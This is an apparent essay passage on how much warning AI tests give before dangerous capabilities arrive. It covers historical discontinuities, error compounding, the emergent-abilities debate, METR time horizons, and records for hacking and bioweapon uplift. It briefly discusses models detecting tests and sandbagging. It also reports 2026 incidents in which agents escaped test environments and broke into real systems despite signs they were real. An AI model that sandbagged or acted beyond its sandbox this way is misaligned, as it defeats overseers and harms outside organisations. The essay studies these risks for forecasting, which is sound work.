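| Event | Years of earlier progress | Multiple of the previous record | Time to gain as much if performance doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor, 1987 | 140 | 2.7 | 6 months |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | 4 | 8 months |
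| Great Eastern, 1858, by weight | 407 | 5 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | 35 | 20 months |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | 2,250 | 3.7 years |

The figures in the last column are modest, but such a field also gives little warning. If tests give their first credible sign at half the danger level, steady progress would reach the danger level four months later. All five jumps more than doubled the previous record, so any of them could have taken a system from just below half the danger level to beyond the full level in one step, with no warning from that test.

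### How often there was notice

Most technologies go through any given decade without a sudden jump. AI Impacts' rate of one large, robust jump per thousand years implies about a 1% chance that a single trend will have one in ten years. The same data also imply a 1.4% chance that each new record is such a jump, so a field that sets ten records in a decade would have about a 13% chance of at least one. AI systems set records often, so the yearly rate may understate the chance of a jump in AI.

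For the jumps that did happen, the amount of notice varied widely:

| Event | Best sign beforehand | Approximate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | no record of the planning | unknown |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | construction in public view | 4 years |
| First working Atlantic cable, 1858 | a failed attempt in 1857 | 1 year |
| Second working cable, 1866 | the first, which worked for about a month | 8 years |
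| Paris Gun, 1918 | none outside the German military | none |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | the speed and range of aeroplanes, and the prize | 6 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | construction in public view | 4 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | published discovery of fission | 6½ years for physicists, none for the public |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | the range of rockets | 13 years |
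| Superconductor, 1987 | the 1986 ceramic | a year or less |

Only the flight and the missile could have been predicted years ahead from a steady trend in something else. For four others, people had a year or more of warning because engineers had already tried the same thing or were building it publicly.

These figures are generous, because the right sign is much easier to pick out afterwards. A forecaster in 1913 would also have seen prizes that nobody went on to win and prototypes that led nowhere. A sign also doesn't help people who are not looking for it. One reader of Sempere's survey argued that the useful question is whether a change was sudden for those who had to react to it. The reader gave the example of large ships as seen from Tokugawa Japan, which was largely closed to the outside world.

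The public had the least warning of the superconductor, which came from a basic discovery, and of the Paris Gun and the atomic bomb, which governments developed in secret. AI companies also do much of their research in private and sometimes find new methods, so outsiders cannot count on as much warning as newspaper readers had before the first transatlantic flight.

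## Why steady improvement can look sudden in AI tests

People could foresee some of the historical jumps because a related quantity had improved steadily for years, as the range of aeroplanes did before the first transatlantic flight. Similarly, AI models may steadily get better at the parts of a task while their scores on the whole task stay near zero and then climb most of the way to 100% within a few years. Premise 3, that dangerous abilities become visible only near the danger level, therefore depends partly on whether testers measure the parts or only the whole task.

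### Long tasks and small errors

Suppose that a cyberattack takes 100 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, its chance of completing n steps is:

success = pⁿ

On a task that requires getting 100 steps right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

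The table follows a hypothetical series of models whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% |

Someone who ran only the 100-step test would see almost no progress until year 3, and the models would pass 50% in year 5. The 10-step test shows progress from the start. The models' score of 60% on it in year 2 implies that they get 95% of steps right. Anyone who also knew that the error rate was halving each year could have forecast in year 2 that the models would pass 50% on the 100-step test in year 5.

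To find the length of task that a model completes half the time, set pⁿ to 0.5 and solve for n:

50% length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step

If errors are independent and any error causes failure, a model that is 95% reliable per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 14-step task. At 99% reliability, the same chance holds for 69 steps, and at 99.9% for 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to explain why short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on single steps, but it roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

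### Whether the failure rate stays constant

The same reasoning works when researchers measure tasks in time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and records how long each task takes a human professional. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, so its 50% length works like the half-life of a radioactive element. For any other success rate q:

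length at success rate q = 50% length × ln q ÷ ln 0.5

By this formula, if the agent completes half of tasks of a given length, it completes 80% of tasks a third as long, 99% of tasks a seventieth as long, and 1% of tasks 6.6 times as long. If these lengths double every seven months, the rate Ord used, models start to complete 1% of tasks of a given length about 19 months before they complete half of them. They reach 99% more than three years after they reach half. An attacker who can try hundreds of times without getting caught could therefore use an ability years before one who gets a single chance.

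METR's data depart somewhat from the constant rate. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% lengths at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% lengths, not a third. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve:

success on a task of length t = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^κ)

λ sets the scale, and κ sets how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1, while each extra minute adds less risk than the one before if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

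If κ is 0.6 rather than 1, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time (its 99% length) is about 1/1,200 of the length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% length), instead of 1/70. The agent also completes 1% of tasks that are 24 times as long as its 50% length, instead of 6.6 times. It would therefore start to succeed occasionally at long tasks earlier, but become highly reliable at them later. However, the data are weak evidence about such extreme success rates. Hamilton's curve and METR's each fit seven of the 14 models better than the other did, yet Ord notes that they imply 99% lengths that differ by a factor of 20.

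*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that one cannot tell from these curves whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 5% risk. Agents would then complete 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 57.6% of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second, although it is constant for each kind of task.

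Zhao also tested a small reasoning model on chains of arithmetic, running 100 problems eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Squaring the short-task success rate predicts 76% success on all 48 steps, but the actual rate was less than 25%. Further experiments showed that most of the drop on the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Forecasts from short tests can therefore be too high. Overestimates are safer than underestimates for warning time because they lead to early warnings, but repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore the warnings.

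Success also depends heavily on the particular task. Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that a model's repeated runs at one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent. Testers who repeat a single dangerous task may therefore see few successes before the model succeeds regularly. Trying many different tasks of the same kind gives them a better chance of seeing an early sign.

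Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that improves steadily will pass through this range quickly, so the length of task it can complete may jump from 3 minutes to 30 and then take much longer to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### When one part is missing

The calculation for long tasks assumes that a model can do every step at least some of the time. If it lacks one necessary skill altogether, it fails every time, however good it is at the rest. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection, and models master these skills in years 2, 4 and 7. Models would score zero on a test of the whole attack until year 7, but separate tests of each skill would show in year 4 that only one was missing.

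*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes experiments in which models abruptly gained simple abilities, such as copying a string of text, at a point in training that varied with their random starting values. Each gain coincided with the model learning a particular attention pattern, which determines which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the finished pattern into an earlier version of a model, the ability appeared early, so the other parts it needed must already have been in place. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often.

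A model can also be too small to have a given ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers.

### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored almost zero on three-digit addition and subtraction. The score jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The score of Google's LaMDA didn't jump until 68 billion parameters.

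Developers could also misread a failure as permanent. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in test scores came from the choice of scoring method. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point only if the model rated the correct option highest. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability p⁵, so steady progress on digits looks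 sudden under exact matching. When GPT-3 models received partial credit for nearly correct answers, their scores improved smoothly with model size.

They also gave the models more questions and found that even the small ones scored above chance at exact arithmetic. A short test can easily miss rare successes. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a 100-question test will give it a score of zero about nine times out of ten. Testers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

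Wei and colleagues had already conceded that all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual gains. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports two further replies. Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. Computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

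Wei's reply is even stronger for dangerous abilities. An attack that gets 99 steps right and fails on the last may do no harm, so the danger can arrive suddenly even if the skills behind it grew smoothly. Partial credit can still give early warning of that danger. Partial ability can also be dangerous if a skilled person supplies the missing steps, and a test that makes the model work alone would then detect the danger too late.

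All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden results, but some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount. That probability began to rise only after the models' general error in predicting text fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps on several continuous measures.

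### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers have since made some progress on Li's problem. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values, and tracked when each learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous word. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The median warning time was 975 training steps, about 15% of training.

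Howe then tried an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose. In each of ten runs where the models could not acquire induction, the component still formed and caused a false alarm. A stricter rule that combined several signs caused none. The method works only if researchers already know which components an ability depends on, and nobody knows this for an ability as broad as hacking. So far Howe has tested the method only on small models.

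Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid the need for such a list by giving a model an expert's written solution and measuring how highly it rates each word the expert used next. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still rate the right steps highly when it reads them.

They tested this on saved versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. Using data from the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, and the largest was 6.9. Forecasts based on the model's general error in predicting text were off by 5.9 points on average, and forecasts based on the amount of computing used were off by 5.5.

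These errors are small, but the forecasts used the model's early test scores, which testers of a new dangerous ability may not have. The results therefore do not show that the method can predict when a score will first rise above zero. Patel and colleagues also have not shown that it can forecast scores on hard reasoning problems or on tasks for AI agents.

Both methods make their predictions during a single training run, before the model is finished. In a three-month run, Howe's method would give about two weeks' notice, and a forecast like Patel and colleagues' would be possible after about five days. Only people inside the developer would have this notice.

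Predicting the abilities of later models is harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scores often follow simple formulas in controlled experiments, but that noisy measurements and differences in training methods frequently break these patterns in practice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also states that reliably predicting particular abilities from a model's scale remains a challenge.

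### Abilities that weak elicitation misses

All these methods assume that testers draw out what a model can already do, a process called elicitation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says testers should put as much effort into this as a motivated attacker would. It concedes that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough, because further improvement is always possible. A low score therefore reflects both the model and how testers used it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that models that fail without tools or other support often succeed with better elicitation.

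Reasoning step by step can produce large gains. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a list of words. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it could not reliably handle even four words. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason step by step, managed more than 100. That is a gain of at least 25 times, or about 4.6 doublings. If the manageable length doubled every four months, someone who tested models only on immediate answers would notice a given level of ability about 18 months late.

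Testers can also dismiss a useful technique because they tried it on a model that was too small. According to Wei and colleagues, prompting models to write out their reasoning worked better than asking for direct answers only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved that of models with about 100 billion. Toner raised the possibility that people could invent a better technique only after a model's release. By then, the developer may no longer be able to add safeguards to copies that others have downloaded.

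A model might also recognise a test and perform worse on it than in ordinary use. Training might produce this behaviour by accident, or someone might build it in deliberately. Partial credit and extra questions would help little, because the model could hold back on those too. Google DeepMind recommends active elicitation partly to check for this. A higher score after further training would suggest that the first score was too low, but an unchanged score would not prove that the model lacks the ability.

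### What better measurement can reveal

| Why an ability seems to appear suddenly | What could show it earlier | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate over a long task | Shorter tasks and error rates per step | A longer task makes the same steps harder |
| Scoring is all-or-nothing | Partial credit and many more attempts | The underlying skill itself jumps |
| One necessary part is missing | A separate test for each part | Nobody knows the part is necessary, or models gain it abruptly |
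| Elicitation is weak | Better prompts, tools and further training | Someone finds a better technique later |
| The model holds back | Further training as a check | The model holds back despite the training |

Premise 3 is weakest for long tasks and all-or-nothing scoring. In those cases, some underlying quantity usually improves steadily, and testers can measure it years before the apparent jump if they choose the right tests and run enough attempts. Testers can also improve weak elicitation with more effort, but only as far as the techniques known at the time allow.

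Premise 3 is stronger when a model suddenly acquires the last missing part of an ability or hides what it can do. Even then, tests of the other parts can show that only one is missing. A developer can't tell from this when the ability will arrive, but has a reason to finish the safeguards before the next model.

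## How much notice AI measurements have given so far

A developer that finds its model lacks only one part of a dangerous ability needs to know how fast models are improving. Forecasters mostly judge this by METR's time horizon, which now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's March 2025 estimate of seven months. Developers' public records also show that their specific warnings about two dangerous abilities, hacking and help with biological weapons, came only two to five months before they announced a model they treated as dangerous.

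### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

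An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the results:

success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 70 minutes.

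The same curve is a poor guide to rare successes. With those numbers, it implies that the model would complete 1% of tasks that are 2,100 times as long as its horizon and would take a person more than twelve years of full-time work. METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. Testers who worry about attackers who can try many times therefore have to count rare successes directly.

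A time horizon is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than what an experienced employee could.

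### A doubling time that keeps getting shorter

METR's first paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also raised the possibility that the doubling time had fallen to four months in 2024 (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

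METR revised its tests in January 2026. The new version has 228 tasks, including 155 of the old version's 170, according to Zhao. The essay *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of about four months. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

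The last column of the table gives the resulting notice, which is the time between the first model to complete 1% of tasks of a given length and the first to complete half of them, assuming a constant chance of failure per minute.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 1% to 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 19 months |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5 times | 12 months |
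| METR, January 2026 | 4 months | 8 times | 11 months |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 10 months |

Anyone who planned around the first estimate would have expected nine months more notice than the latest estimate gives, with no change in the tests' sensitivity.

The estimates in this table are not independent evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, because they cover many of the same models. Zhao also warns that METR's two earlier sets of results share too many tasks to count as separate confirmations. A single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would produce much the same numbers as a continuous acceleration. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola did. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the January 2026 data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The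 next doubling should take about 3.6 months if there was one switch, and less if progress is still accelerating.

The doubling time also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the length of the longest tasks at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also sometimes fail. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A planner who cares when models overtake experts would have had much less notice than one who watched METR's standard plot.

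### When models outgrow the test

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, and needs plenty of tasks that the model fails to do so. It began to run out of them in early 2026. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

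The estimate for the previous model was hardly more precise. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and argues that there is too little data to draw reliable conclusions.

When a test is saturated, small choices in the analysis matter a great deal. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst altered Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and removing them made it steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored highly on a handful of machine learning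 problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Even the lower figure for Opus 4.6 was ahead of the first trend. The best model in METR's March 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached 7 hours 11 minutes in October 2026 and 12 hours in March 2027. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, eight months before the first of those dates.

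METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR was already building longer tasks because leading models could complete many of the existing ones. But the plot that includes much longer tasks appeared a year later. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the old plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That was the old plot's last update, and the field's most-watched measure then had no new points for more than six months. At the latest doubling time, horizons would have more than tripled during that gap.

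Even a working test has delays. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and reviewers have to check for cheating. It published a result for Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the model's release, and one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after release. Anyone who relies on these results has that much less time to decide what to do.

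### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she guessed higher in case progress was speeding up.

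METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Within five weeks of Cotra's forecast, the best model had reached half the time horizon she expected after a year, and had covered more than half the doublings needed to get there. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

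A single measurement this uncertain is not enough to refute a forecast. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about the level of its predecessor to well past Cotra's prediction for December. She also relied on other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Still, Cotra is a specialist who had already allowed for acceleration, and seven weeks later she felt she had to more than quadruple her estimate.

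Cotra also suggests why the last stretch might be short. People nearly always divide a year-long software project among several workers, but ten people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug. If all long projects break down into pieces of a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size. Their horizon would then go from weeks to practically unlimited without much further improvement. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, but she expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

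### What the statistical checks found

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, which fails for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Their alternative predicted models' results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. It mostly changed the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

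They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's underlying ability, without converting it into human time, the points nearly coincided with METR's original ones. They are concerned about longer tasks, because nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be barely harder than 30-hour ones, a small improvement could enable models to do tasks across that whole range. If a danger level lay at the top of such a range, a single release could move the horizon from well below it to above it.

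*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human completion times used to measure task length. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals for time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28–47%. In METR's own earlier check, the analyst suspected that the lengths of the longest tasks were probably overestimated, and that correcting them might instead lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%.

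Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR overstates all task lengths by the same factor, the line on its plot is too high but its slope is right, so a forecaster can trust the doubling time more than the horizons themselves. But ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which at the current pace shifts the date of reaching a danger level by more than four months.

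ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time is even shorter than METR's estimate.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. The November update therefore added work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests,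 up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This scale has too few steps to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that real work is harder for AI than METR's standard tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform inside the company, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that these agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This puts their time horizon on real research at no more than a few hours, nine months after METR put Opus 4.6's at 12 hours on test tasks.

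In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations come from scores on Epoch's capability index, so that index's problems also affect the comparison. Taken at face value, a factor of 33 is a delay of five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, so METR's tests would give more warning of what models can do in practice than the doubling time suggests. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which would make the delay even longer.

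How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Developers can train models on hacking and score the results automatically, because a program that exploits a software flaw either gets into the computer or does not. METR's tasks include some in computer security. Making a biological weapon involves laboratory work, where success is slow and expensive to confirm. The trend on test tasks is therefore probably a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons.

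### The record for hacking

The first strong signs came in late 2025. In November Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. On 10 December OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach the level of hacking ability it classes as "high". Its models' score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Also in December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

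OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after its warning, and as a precaution treated the model as having reached the "high" level.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that its hacking ability was a leap beyond earlier models'. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

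A seven-month jump is tiny compared with the historical ones, which were worth a century or more of earlier progress, but it removed most of the warning time. Someone who extrapolated the trend in December 2025 would have expected this level of exploitation skill in about November 2026, eleven months later, but it arrived after four months.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Organisations outside Project Glasswing therefore had two months between learning of the ability and the public being able to buy access to a similar model, though the safeguards limited its use for attacks. Models that anyone can download come later. If they trail by 3 to 12 months, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, they will reach the level of Mythos Preview between July 2026 and April 2027.

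### The record for biology

Warnings about biological weapons started earlier and were vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI made specific forecasts in February 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, it wrote that its next model might well need the stricter protections it calls ASL-3. The next day, OpenAI wrote in the safety documentation for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon.

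Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI switched on its equivalent on 17 July with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic had given the public three months' notice, and OpenAI had given nearly five.

Each company said that it could no longer confidently rule out that its model had reached the danger level, and acted as a precaution. Neither had a test showing that its model had reached that level. The date on which models actually reached it is therefore unknown and may be later, in which case the true warning was longer than these figures suggest.

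The table lists the dates for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. The open-weight row is based on an assumed delay of 3 to 12 months after the public announcement.

| | Hacking: Claude Mythos Preview | Biology: Claude Opus 4 | Biology: ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specific warning | December 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Model exists inside the developer | before April 2026 | before May 2025 | before July 2025 |
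| Tests detect the ability, or cannot rule it out | by April 2026 | by May 2025 | by July 2025 |
| Public learns of it | April 2026 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| General release with safeguards | June 2026 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Comparable open-weight model | July 2026 to April 2027 | August 2025 to May 2026 | October 2025 to July 2026 |
| Months from warning to public announcement | 4 | 3 | 5 |
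| Months from announcement to general release | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Months from announcement to open weights | 3 to 12 | 3 to 12 | 3 to 12 |

The interval between when a capability first exists and when it is detected is the hardest to determine. The announcements show only that both happened before the public heard. In the two biology cases, customers got the model on the same day they learned how seriously its developer took the danger. Any buffer for outsiders came from the safeguards and from the time before open-weight models, to which a company's safeguards do not apply, caught up.

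### Incidents that came before a test result

Unlike these cases, some of the events of summer 2026 did not begin with a measurement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes revelations that agents from leading companies had escaped their test environments and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies knowing. In four cases that Anthropic reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. They had been told that everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that the systems were real.

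The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender see these events as ordinary security failures. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"), they argue that talk of runaway models shifts blame from the company to its product. They have a point, since a properly isolated test computer would have prevented the break-ins. But their argument does not help much with warning time, because a company that fails to notice its own agents on other people's computers has missed a warning sign, whatever the cause.

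The incidents are weaker evidence of a hidden skill, because developers already knew that their models could hack and had been saying so since the previous winter. But no test had shown that agents would reach real targets and continue despite evidence that the targets were real. Testing a model's capabilities in a sealed environment would not have revealed this. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had no warning.

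### How much notice people actually had

Specific public warnings came between eight weeks (for GPT-5.3-Codex) and nearly five months (for ChatGPT agent) before the developer announced a model that it treated as dangerous. These periods are relevant to people who worry about what happens inside the company or among its customers. A bank or hospital that mainly fears attackers with freely downloadable models had longer, between 7 and 16 months from the warnings of December 2025, to prepare for hacking at the level of Mythos Preview.

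Four models from two companies are a small sample. The companies also chose when to publish, and a less open developer might have given the public no warning. Anthropic and OpenAI could see their models' scores rising before they published anything, so they had more notice than the public, though outsiders cannot measure how much more.

Vaguer signs came much earlier. Amodei's testimony came 22 months before Anthropic's protections, almost the two years that a legislature might need to pass a law. His forecast was still slightly late, because Anthropic switched the protections on two months before the start of the window he gave, July 2025 to July 2026.

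## Whether AI that does AI research shortens the final stretch

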